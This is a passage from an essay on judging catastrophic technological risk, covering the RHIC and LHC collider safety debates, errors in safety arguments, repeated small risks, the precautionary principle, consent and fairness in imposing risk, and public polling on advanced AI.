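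Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000) concluded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that well-established physical laws ruled out all three disaster scenarios, and they saw no reason to delay the machine. They also considered cosmic rays, natural particles that strike the Moon at very high energies. If such collisions could start a disaster, the Moon should not have survived billions of years of them. A separate team used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the risk from strangelets was below 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years of operation.

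That calculation took about 30 steps. Ord and his co-authors point out that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error. That chance is far larger than the risk the calculation was supposed to rule out.

The physicist Adrian Kent had already objected that the bounds were less reassuring than they looked. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied them by a world population of 6 billion. A risk of 2 in 100 million comes to 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that any government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. On the Brookhaven team's most cautious assumptions, the figure was 60,000. In the first version of their paper, the team had described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The team withdrew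 such comments after Kent's criticism, but as far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh authorisation. Kent stresses that these figures are upper limits, and that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. He had also misstated one of the bounds by a factor of two, which he corrected in 2015.

RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a gap in the argument that the Earth's survival shows such disasters are rare. People can only find themselves on a planet that has not been destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence of how often planets are destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that doesn't depend on our own survival. Other planets and very old stars have survived too, which is evidence against a danger from black holes and strangelets. For the collapse of empty space, they used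 the date when the Earth formed, arguing that if such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. From this they derived an upper limit of 1 in a trillion per year for the risk from colliders.

Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, replied that the repair contained a fundamental error. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whenever it formed, so the Earth's age is not evidence about the rate. Capable people produced the original argument, the attempted repair and the criticism, yet they still disagreed about a limit that one side called reassuringly small.

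The argument about black holes changed even more. In 1999 one of the Brookhaven authors, Frank Wilczek, gave reasons why colliders of the time could not produce them, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts how advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. According to Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, CERN's 2003 safety report instead relied on black holes evaporating. Critics asked what would happen if they didn't. By 2008 CERN had a longer answer, which Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, set out in several layers:

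| Argument | What it relies on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity between particles is too weak for the LHC to make a black hole | General relativity at very small distances | Space has extra dimensions |
| Any black hole would decay almost at once | Quantum mechanics and Hawking radiation, which no experiment had directly detected | Some unknown effect prevents the decay |
| Cosmic rays would have left stable, electrically charged black holes inside the Earth and Sun, which are still here | Well-tested physics of charged particles | Stable black holes lose their charge |
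| Stable, uncharged black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see | Models of how black holes absorb matter, and observations of white dwarfs and neutron stars | The models or the observations are wrong |

### Independent arguments and unlikely disasters

Ord and his co-authors praise this layered approach. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the chance of disaster in that case is 1 in 1,000, as assumed earlier, the possibility of error adds 1 in a billion to the risk. Developers can therefore answer the objection by finding more such arguments, even though they can never prove any one infallible.

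It is difficult to make the two arguments independent. Suppose both use an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false. The possibility of error then adds about 1 in 10 million to the estimated risk, a hundred times as much as before. A false shared assumption could undermine both arguments, just as the failure of a shared power supply could disable both a reactor's cooling and its containment. Kent noted that the evidence from the Moon and stars itself relied on theoretical assumptions, so it might not count if the theory was wrong.

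A connection between arguments can sometimes strengthen a safety case. An uncharged, stable black hole could get past the first three layers in the table. But in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) point out that black holes lose charge through a process physically very similar to evaporation. For a black hole to be both stable and uncharged, something would have to prevent evaporation while still allowing some way of losing charge. They then argue that even such black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs that have lasted for billions of years. Johnson notes that this last argument relied on eight particular stars, yet a CERN committee described the resulting safety report as "proof".

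Another reply is that a flawed argument for safety doesn't make disaster likely. If a student makes an arithmetical error in proving that a bridge is safe, the bridge will usually still stand. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how physicists abandoned one set of reasons for the LHC's safety after another, but adds that this doesn't mean the machine is dangerous. Both colliders have since run for years without harm, though Tegmark and Bostrom would point out that nobody would have survived to observe a disaster.

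This reply concerns P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord's team admit that they have very little idea what it is, but argue that a low value also needs support. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that only 1 in 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's contains a serious error. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster given such an error would still have to be below 0.15 per cent for the risk to be acceptable. They think that assuming so low a figure requires a substantial argument, and that the safety report should not settle the matter.

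They also apply the objection to their own argument. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the risk rises from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million. To catch more errors, they recommend a "blue" team to assess the risk and a "red" team to attack the assessment. Kent (2000) had proposed much the same in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, because even a 1 in a million chance of error is alarming when the whole world is at stake.

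### Hazards missing from the list

Assessors can also be right about every hazard they consider and still miss one. A reviewer can check every item on their list without noticing the omission, and failing to think of another hazard does not show that there is none. Rechecking his figures would not have shown Lord Kelvin that his estimate of the Earth's age left out radioactivity.

The LHC review covered every speculative danger that Ellis and his co-authors found in the scientific literature. It left out dangers physicists had not yet imagined, but the cosmic-ray argument partly makes up for that gap. The review estimates that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth. This is evidence against any disaster such collisions would cause, including those nobody has thought of. The comparison isn't exact, because new particles made by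 cosmic rays usually fly off at high speed, while those made in a collider can be slow enough to stay. The physicists therefore also needed evidence from dense stars, which would stop even the fast particles.

Evidence about a whole class of outcomes is the best answer to the objection that a risk assessment may have missed hazards, but such evidence exists for few new technologies. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit doesn't generally apply to disasters that only new technology makes possible, such as extinction through engineered microorganisms. Advanced AI systems also have no natural equivalent that has already occurred 100,000 times.

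Developers can use safeguards that work against hazards nobody has identified. A containment building holds in radioactive material whatever caused the leak, and a company that expands slowly has time to notice surprises. These safeguards help only if the unidentified hazard doesn't disable them too. Demanding a complete list of hazards before anyone acts would be unreasonable, since no ordinary activity could meet that standard. A developer does need evidence that the hazards missing from the list are unlikely to add much to the total risk.

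### Small risks repeated

A correct estimate for one occasion can also mislead if people take the risk many times. If each run has a probability p of disaster, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each launch carries an independent 1 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 per cent over ten launches and 63 per cent over a hundred. A regulator who approves a hundred launches because each carries a risk of only 1 per cent therefore makes disaster more likely than not. To keep the total risk over a hundred launches to 1 per cent, each launch would need a risk of about 1 in 10,000.

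The team that used exploding stars to assess RHIC got this wrong when they said their result meant the collider was safe to run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that their bound allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth during that time. The period contains 50 million ten-year runs, and if each carried the maximum risk of 2 in 100 million, the chance of at least one catastrophe would again be 63 per cent.

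Risks don't always add up in this way. If developers learn enough from each run to halve the risk of the next, a risk that starts at 1 per cent never reaches 2 per cent in total. Sometimes the 1 per cent reflects doubt about a fixed fact, such as whether a certain kind of collision always produces a killer strangelet. If it does, the first run is fatal; otherwise every run is safe, so a hundred runs are no more dangerous than one. That argument is less reassuring for a technology that changes between runs, as AI does with each new model.

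### Precaution and irreversible loss

Under the precautionary principle, people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. Versions of the principle vary in strength. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, held that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection of the environment where serious or irreversible damage threatens. The Wingspread Statement, drawn up by scientists and activists in 1998, went further and put the burden of proof on those who want to carry out a potentially harmful activity. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study of AI, describes a weaker reading that permits governments to restrict an uncertain danger but doesn't require them to. Even this reading can help a government facing claims under international economic law.

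The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made a more demanding argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). When a technology could threaten humanity's existence, decision-makers should give the bad prognosis priority over the good one. Long-range predictions are unreliable, and modern technology advances in large steps that leave little time to correct mistakes. Every gamble also puts other people's interests at stake, and Jonas thought nobody was entitled to stake the existence of humanity. He allowed that a leader might risk everything to prevent the worst evil, but not to gain a greater good, which people can live without.

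Bostrom compares superintelligence to surgery for a dying patient. The comparison can be read as an attempt to meet this condition, since it presents AI as a rescue. Jonas could reply that humanity as a whole is not dying, even though every person will die.

A related argument is that averages can mislead when a loss is final. For example, a bet might triple your money if a coin lands heads and take all of it if the coin lands tails. If you stake everything each time, your expected wealth grows by half with every toss. After ten tosses it is about 58 times what you started with, but you have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having any money left. The bet passes the expected-value test every time, even though almost everyone who keeps taking it loses everything.

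*The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) therefore separates ruin from ordinary harm. It recommends weighing harms against benefits in the usual way when the harm is local and recoverable. It reserves precaution for irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, which it argues people should avoid however large the benefits. This narrower principle would let a town build a chemical plant but might forbid an engineered organism that could spread worldwide. It also explains why many people would refuse a small chance of extinction even when the expected benefits exceed the expected harm.

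In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which is that nearly every choice carries some risk of serious harm, including the choice to regulate or stop. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, which causes illness and warms the climate. A principle that forbids any option that might cause serious harm would forbid nuclear power, coal and doing without electricity. Sunstein thought people find the principle helpful only because they notice some of the risks and overlook the others. He accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes, provided that people also consider the costs of preventing them.

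A similar problem arises over whether AI systems can suffer, since treating them as sentient is risky and so is not doing so. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) notes that the precautionary principle needs a probability threshold above which protection begins. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can say with confidence whether a system meets it. The version discussed there also requires only fairly cheap measures, so it would not require a halt to AI development, which would be expensive.

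Sunstein's objection defeats the idea that precaution always means stopping, but it doesn't show that the risks on each side are equal. If people pause a technology by mistake, they can usually resume later, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. A pause does cause some irreversible harm, because some people die waiting for the technology's benefits, and a rival may use the time to build something worse. But most of what humanity could gain from the technology would still be available afterwards. Irreversibility is therefore a better argument for a moratorium than for permanent abandonment, which might give up the benefits for good.

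Kent answered the complaint that strict limits on catastrophic risk would stop scientific progress. He conceded that they might delay or prevent some interesting experiments, but wanted specific examples before accepting that they would stop much else. He thought that more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the risk bounds for RHIC a great deal. Later evidence partly supports him. Measurements from RHIC helped Ellis and his co-authors argue that strangelets were even less likely to be produced at the LHC than at RHIC. They compared making one at the LHC to producing an ice cube in a furnace. But those measurements also favour learning by doing, since they came from running the machine whose safety was in question.

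### If the numbers are unreliable for both sides

If assessors can't estimate the risk well enough to justify going ahead, it isn't obvious that anyone can estimate it well enough to justify stopping. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue against relying on estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. There are no past cases to count. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Estimates of the AI risk therefore rest on personal judgement, and they differ by a factor of 100 or more.

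A forecaster's good record on other questions is also weak evidence that their estimates of rare disasters are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who knows it too but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95 per cent confidence that the first was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the risk of rare disasters by a factor of thousands, and nobody could tell from their record.

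Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for unique or rare events can still be useful to policymakers. But Lohn, in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), finds little empirical basis for estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe and recommends ways of expressing uncertainty that don't require a single probability.

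Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help whether the risk is high or low. They add that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting below their essay asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. If a 10 per cent estimate of extinction risk is too poorly supported to justify a ban, a developer's belief that the risk is very small is no better supported unless the developer has another kind of evidence.

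The philosopher David Thorstad (2025) raises a similar problem in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He objects that people who concede a disaster is unlikely often still give it a 1 per cent chance, which they say is enough to make it a priority, without offering new evidence for that figure. Anyone can invent a terrible future, such as one in which a dictator named Carol tortures everybody for a very long time, and demand that others take it seriously. Many of these futures are incompatible, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. Thorstad wants direct arguments that a particular future is plausible before anyone multiplies its probability by an enormous loss.

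Thorstad's objection also applies to the formula from Ord and his co-authors, because someone has to choose the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. They used 1 in 1,000 for illustration. If the right figure is 1 in a billion, the possibility of error hardly matters. Thorstad also wants better evidence for the "time of perils". A version of that idea supports the argument for faster growth, so his demand counts against that argument as well as against caution.

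The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that people disagree about which claims are initially implausible, so Thorstad can't treat his own starting probabilities as the default and require everyone else to argue against them. This seems right, but it leaves two people with different starting probabilities and no shared evidence to settle their disagreement. The decision then depends heavily on who has to prove their case.

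Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of justification on those who want restrictions, arguing that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The opposing view puts the burden on whoever creates the hazard. The developer chooses to create it, usually knows most about it and gains most if the technology succeeds, while other people bear much of the possible loss, including the loss of their own freedoms in a disaster. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites an official commentary on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which recognises that some developers can't proceed unless they are "reasonably sure" their work will not have harmful implications.

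Neither side's burden of proof can be unlimited, because a developer can't prove that nothing will ever go wrong and a critic can't be expected to prove a catastrophe before it happens. Ord's team faced the objection that their argument would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can rule out that it would destroy the world. They answered that there is no plausible way for this to happen, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster. It therefore seems fair to require critics to first describe a credible way in which the technology could cause the harm, which excludes the cases of the pencil and the dictator named Carol. The developer should then have to answer with evidence, and pointing out that the critics' probabilities are unreliable should not count as an answer.

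If the developer can't answer, the second premise fails, and so does the case for proceeding that depends on it. That doesn't prove that stopping is better. A ban can have its own dangers, and its proponents have to give credible reasons for thinking that these are smaller or easier to reverse. To do that, they need to compare the ban with the other options, including a temporary pause, but they don't need an exact probability of extinction.

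## Who may accept a risk on behalf of others

The third premise of the case for proceeding is that an acceptable level of risk exists and that someone entitled to set it has done so. A limit such as 1 large radiation release in a million years is a choice, and most of the people who live with the consequences have no part in making it. One way round this problem is to infer the limit from the public's own behaviour.

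### Reading acceptable risk from behaviour

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer and advocate of nuclear power, made the best-known attempt to work out, without asking people, which risks they accept, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, he assumed that society had reached an "essentially optimum" balance of risks and benefits by trial and error. If so, accident records already show what people find acceptable.

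For each activity, Starr estimated the chance of death per hour of exposure and the yearly benefit in dollars, measured by what people spent on the activity or what it added to their income. He then plotted risk against benefit. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) lists his main results. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify eight times the risk. The risk of death from disease also seemed to act as a yardstick, because the danger of driving had fallen to about that level by the time nearly everyone travelled by car. Starr's benchmark for nuclear power stations was the number of deaths caused by conventional ones, which he put at four a year for every million kilowatts.

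This method has a liberal justification. *Philosophical Origins of the Economic Valuation of Life* links the study of "revealed preferences" to the idea that the state should respect people's own decisions, even when different behaviour would make them richer or healthier. A climber who knows the danger and goes anyway shows that the climb is worth the risk to her. But she both chooses the risk and gets the benefit. A person's death from power station smoke doesn't show that she accepted the risk, because she may not have known about it, may have lacked the money to move, or may have objected and lost.

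Starr's figures also held up poorly when Otway and Cohen reanalysed them. In the curves they fitted to his data, acceptable risk rose with the 1.8 power of the benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve had only three usable points: cars, airlines and electricity. The two curves crossed, so the ratio between them was not a constant 1,000. Starr had also found that miners' accident rates rose with the cube of their wages, but miners earn most of their wage for the work itself. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the work, the remaining pay rose roughly in proportion to the risk. Larger coal mines generally paid more than small ones, despite having fewer accidents.

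The benefits are just as hard to measure. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while Otway and Cohen show that another reasonable method gives about $100. Under Starr's cubic rule, that difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000. Otway and Cohen conclude that there is probably no simple mathematical law of acceptable risk, though they note that Starr attached proper caveats to his results.

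Even with better data, showing that society tolerates a risk would not show that the risk is acceptable. If the risks society tolerates were always close to the best balance of risk and benefit, no long-established practice could have been much too dangerous, including the use of asbestos in the 1960s. Starr's finding that people demand much greater safety when they haven't chosen a risk is more plausible than his exact ratio. If the finding is right, a developer can't defend a danger to the whole public by pointing out that people accept the risks of skiing.

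### Asking people instead

In a 1978 reply to Starr, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how much risk would be acceptable for each. The respondents generally thought that existing risks were too high. They also saw little systematic relationship between those risks and the benefits, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption that society had already balanced them.

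Respondents called higher levels of risk acceptable when the benefits were greater, which supported part of his theory. But Slovic and colleagues report that this tolerance depends not only on whether people choose the risk, but also on how familiar and controllable the danger is, how well people understand it, whether it could cause a catastrophe, and whether its burdens are distributed fairly.

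The same line of research found that experts' judgements of risk closely follow the number of deaths expected each year. Laypeople can estimate annual deaths reasonably well when asked, but their judgements of risk also reflect other concerns, such as threats to future generations. Some disputes that seem to come from public ignorance may therefore be disagreements about what should count. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths, and Slovic and his co-authors expected few if any later ones. It still damaged the whole American nuclear industry, and they suggest that people took it as a warning of future trouble.

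Seventy-six members of a civic organisation don't represent the United States, but later surveys of other groups also found that people considered most existing risks too high. A more serious weakness is that survey respondents don't have to pay for the safety they ask for, and might refuse if it meant higher electricity bills. Neither surveys of what people say they want nor studies of what they will pay for, given the choices they have, produce an agreed limit. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, reviewed work in psychology, sociology and political science and doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold of risk.

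Saying that a risk is acceptable doesn't give anyone permission to impose it. A woman who tells a researcher that a risk of 1 in 100,000 sounds acceptable hasn't authorised a company to impose it on her, let alone on her neighbours.

### Winner's objection to the word "risk"

The political theorist Langdon Winner (1986) argued that critics of technology lose ground as soon as they agree to call a hazard a risk. His chapter on this in *The Whale and the Reactor*, "On Not Hitting the Tar-Baby", takes its title from a folk tale in which a rabbit punches a figure made of tar and gets stuck.

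Winner's first example is a deep, open pit beside a path where children walk to school. If people regard it as a hazard, they will insist that whoever is responsible fill it in or fence it off. If they regard it as a risk, they will ask how likely a child is to fall in, how badly she would be hurt and how much a fence would cost. These are sensible questions, but the pit stays open while experts work on the answers.

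The delay can be long because people start to judge responsibility by scientific standards of proof. Winner asks why a suspected danger should have to pass researchers' 5 per cent significance test, since this presumes that a harmful practice is safe until somebody proves otherwise. His example is Love Canal, an abandoned chemical dump in New York State. A geneticist reported that residents seemed to have more chromosome damage than normal and faced a higher risk of cancer and miscarriage, but he urged caution because he had no comparison group. Winner remarks that researchers have to be scrupulous in studying the effects of chemicals that people may dump recklessly.

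The word "risk" also suggests a possible gain. Investors and gamblers take risks in the hope of a profit, whereas nobody asks what benefits an open pit might bring. According to Winner, people who call factory smoke a risk therefore partly concede that they must weigh it against some benefit and that they share in that benefit.

They then face comparisons with the dangers of ordinary life. Winner quotes an advertisement in which Mobil Oil pointed out that lawn mowers, vacuum cleaners, bathtubs and stairs cause accidents too. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls such comparisons a fallacy, because accepting one risk doesn't commit anyone to accepting every smaller one. A tenant who pays £900 a month in rent hasn't agreed to let a stranger take £5 from her purse.

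Finally, existing practice becomes the standard. After decades of pollution, a similar amount looks normal, so people who want to reduce it bear the burden of proof. Winner compares environmentalists who enter the risk debate to newcomers at a poker table where the deck is stacked against them, even if not on purpose. He advises them to keep using the words "pollution" and "injustice".

His argument works best when the harm is already happening and its cause is clear. Love Canal is a weaker example than he thought. In 1984 Clark Heath and colleagues, who did use a comparison group, found no excess chromosome damage among residents. Their result shows why the geneticist was right to be careful, though it doesn't mean the dump was safe. The pit is also an unusually easy case, because it has no benefits and a fence is cheap. A town with ten pits and enough money for three fences has to do a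 risk assessment to decide which pits are the most dangerous.

Winner accepts that "risk" is the right word when the uncertainty is very large, as in early research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. A possible catastrophe from advanced AI would also qualify. But he warns that the debate over whether a lethal microbe might escape from a laboratory could draw attention away from the question of whether people should direct human evolution at all. Similarly, a low estimate of the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system would not settle whether a few companies should control one.

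### The argument for putting numbers on danger

People who look for hazards also need a way to decide when they have looked hard enough. Clark (1980), in *Witches, Floods, and Wonder Drugs*, compares much of the modern search for hazards to the European witch trials, in which no answer could clear the accused. The search ends only when researchers find an effect or run out of money. If a chemical passes a test at one part per billion, they can test for it at one part per trillion, and if it doesn't harm rats, they can try mice.

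Clark describes how the inquisitor Alonso Salazar y Frías examined the evidence from witch trials in Navarre in 1610 and found that most of the original accusations were false. Salazar ordered the Spanish Inquisition to stop using torture and to require independent evidence for every accusation. The number of trials fell sharply. Clark exaggerates the parallel, since a large study that finds no effect at least puts an upper limit on a danger. But he is right that a duty to remove every hazard is unworkable without rules of evidence.

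*Risk Within Reason* (1990), by the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi, argues that society overreacts to vivid but unlikely dangers, such as terrorism and traces of carcinogens, and does too little about cars and diet. People are also likely to demand extravagant protection when somebody else pays for it. Without estimates, money and attention may go to whatever frightens people most, or to whoever has the best lobbyists. The paper also says that society overrates the risks of frontier technologies when those risks are hard to estimate. That may often be true, but a risk can be hard to estimate because it is new, and a new risk may turn out to be large.

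A good reason to publish risk estimates is that numbers can make a decision easier to challenge. Econlib, an online economics library, criticises a calculation based on someone living within 200 metres of a factory for 70 years and spending all day outdoors. Critics could attack that assumption because the assessors had stated it. An official who only calls a factory "safe" or "dangerous" gives them less to attack.

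In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Wildavsky, who defended trial and error, and the anthropologist Mary Douglas tried to explain why people fear some dangers and ignore others. They argued that nobody can attend to every danger, so each group selects those that fit its values and way of life. Entrepreneurs accept financial uncertainty as normal. Environmental groups concentrate on the dangers of industry and technology because a shared threat gives their volunteers a common purpose and keeps them together. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns for free markets, reports that Wildavsky thought the growing power of radical egalitarians mainly explained modern attitudes to risk.

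Douglas and Wildavsky's theory may explain why a campaigner looks for a danger, but it can't be used to determine whether the danger is real. A group that needs a common enemy may still be right that a factory is dangerous. Winner complains that Douglas and Wildavsky could not say whether there was any environmental danger that all reasonable people should take seriously.

The same suspicion applies to developers, whose institutions also reward a particular view of danger. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analysed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. The executives' views varied widely, but a common tactic was to acknowledge risks only as a preamble to proposing more technology. This gives the public reason to distrust a limit chosen by either side alone, although it doesn't prove the executives wrong.

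### Consent and fair shares

People usually accept a risk on someone else's behalf only with that person's consent, as surgeons do. The American philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, in *Risk and Rationality* (1991), argues that consent to industrial risks is often not free or informed. A miner with no savings in a town with one employer has little choice about taking a dangerous job, though economists have treated miners' extra pay as evidence that they agree to the danger. The dilemma she identifies is that the people best able to give free and informed consent are the least likely to accept a serious risk, while those who do accept it often lack the education or alternatives that genuine consent requires.

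She also objects to judging a risk by its average. Suppose a waste dump adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of death for each of 100 people who live beside it and none for the other million people in the region. The average added risk is about 1 in 10 million, which sounds negligible, but each of the 100 still faces a 1 in 1,000 risk. Keeping each source of danger below a limit is not enough either, because the same people may live with many sources, and small risks add up.

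Consent is even harder to obtain when the whole world bears the risk. If everyone had to agree, one person could veto any technology, or veto a ban on it if living without it exposed anyone to danger. Governments already impose some risks without asking each person, for example when they build roads or approve flight paths. Something other than unanimous consent must be able to justify imposing such risks.

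Hansson's answer in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to have other people put them at risk. Applied strictly, that right would forbid driving, because every driver endangers other people. But each person can accept the danger from other drivers in return for being allowed to drive, and nearly everybody gains from the exchange. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. One person may live near a factory and another near an airport, while both use the factory's products and fly.

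Some exchanges leave everyone better off but give almost all the gain to one side. Hansson therefore adds a fairness requirement, under which a risk to a person is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

Hansson's approach can reject a risk that a cost-benefit analysis would accept. Suppose a factory gives a million customers a benefit worth £10 each but exposes one neighbour to a 1 in 100 risk of death. If an economist values a life at £5 million, the expected loss is £50,000 and the benefit is £10 million, so the factory easily passes a cost-benefit test. Hansson would ask what the neighbour gets, and why she should bear so much of the risk. Paying her, moving her or fitting a filter might make the arrangement fair, but benefits to other people would not.

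Hansson's test doesn't give a numerical limit, and people will disagree about what is equitable, but it does show a gap in some arguments for AI. Jones and Bostrom both concluded that poor people should accept larger gambles than rich people, because they have more to gain from faster growth or better medicine. Under Hansson's test, the poor would need a fair claim to those gains, and a developer who offers only the hope that wealth will spread hasn't given them one.

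### Who answers for the harm

A person who accepts a risk for others should be answerable if harm results. In *Gegengifte* (1988), the German sociologist Ulrich Beck used "organised irresponsibility" to describe arrangements in which many institutions help to create a danger and none has to answer for it. Scientists publish the research, companies apply it, regulators set the limits, and courts demand proof that a particular source caused a particular injury. All of them can follow their own rules and the victims may still have nobody to hold responsible.

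Beck's example was a lead crystal factory in the Bavarian town of Altenstadt. Specks of lead and arsenic fell on the town, and anyone could see the dust leaving the chimneys. Yet the judge offered to drop the case in return for a fine of 10,000 marks. The court considered the factory less guilty because three other glassworks nearby released the same pollutants.

Beck also pointed out that engineers call some technologies safe while private insurers refuse to cover the worst accidents. Insurers may refuse because they lack data, so a refusal doesn't prove that a technology is too dangerous. But when a government limits a company's liability, as the United States did for nuclear operators in 1957, it moves part of the possible loss to the public. The company then puts other people's money at risk as well as their lives. No fund could compensate anyone for human extinction, so liability can't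 replace advance permission for that risk.

### Putting the decision to the public

The obvious alternative to individual consent is a democratic decision. Cremer and Kemp argue for one because much research on human extinction rests on unusual moral views. They say the field's dominant approach combines total utilitarianism (which aims for the greatest total well-being) with transhumanism (a belief in technologically enhanced humans) and an overriding concern for the far future. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men.

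Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that unusual beliefs can be correct, but they think it is dangerous to rely on one minority view when people are uncertain about both the facts and the ethics. The choice of values can also change an assessment without changing any estimate of an accident. The approach they criticise treats permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so even a billion fair and sustainable years without major progress would count as a huge loss from stopping. Many voters might think that a good outcome, so an analyst who counts it as a loss has already decided part of the question for them.

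Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study catastrophes separately from the ethics of humanity's future, and to use surveys and deliberation to learn what people want. A citizens' assembly, for example, could hear evidence from developers and critics before recommending a limit. Its recommendation would support the third premise better than a company's own choice would. But a majority can still impose an unfair risk on a minority, one country's voters can't consent for the rest of the world, and children and future generations can't vote.

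The social scientist Jathan Sadowski doubts that more participation is enough. He argues that treating technocracy as a procedural fault that better public meetings can fix is itself technocratic, because it assumes that the right method will solve a political problem. Experts who believe they already have the answer from science see no need for outside opinions, yet organisers of such meetings often assume that the experts are open-minded and the public is curious. Sadowski wants researchers to examine the power of those experts, and says that political contest decides who governs technology.

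The anthropologist Steve Rayner found that the public cares about much more than the size of a risk. People also want to know whether they can trust the institutions in charge, who will be liable if something goes wrong, and whether anyone respected their right to consent. Meeting with people to discuss the probability of an accident does not address these concerns.

Sadowski still considers public participation important for democracy. His criticism suggests judging it by whether the public can say no. If a company consults a citizens' panel about how to release a product but would release it whatever the panel said, the panel has only given advice, and the company has accepted the risk.

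### How much AI risk the public would accept

Opinion polls offer some evidence of what people would say if anyone gave them that choice. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI. Sixty per cent favoured banning the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems were safe before release. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults. Fifty-seven per cent rated the risks of AI to society as high, while 25 per cent rated the benefits as high.

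In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Eighty per cent said it should, while 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. This partly answers the complaint that people ask for safety only when they don't have to give anything up for it, though Gallup didn't specify how much slower development would be.

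The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI development, surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. It reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The 64 per cent is not a majority for a permanent ban, because it includes people who want only a moratorium until safety is proven.

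The polls are good evidence that most respondents in two countries want conditions on AI development, but they don't show how much risk those people would accept, because none of the pollsters asked for a probability. A person who wants AI "proven safe" might mean a 1 in a billion risk of catastrophe, or might mean only that someone independent has tested it. Two of the sponsors also campaign for restrictions, although Gallup's result is in the same direction.

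The Future of Life Institute also organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. Its early signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". This is therefore a moratorium, though it could last indefinitely.

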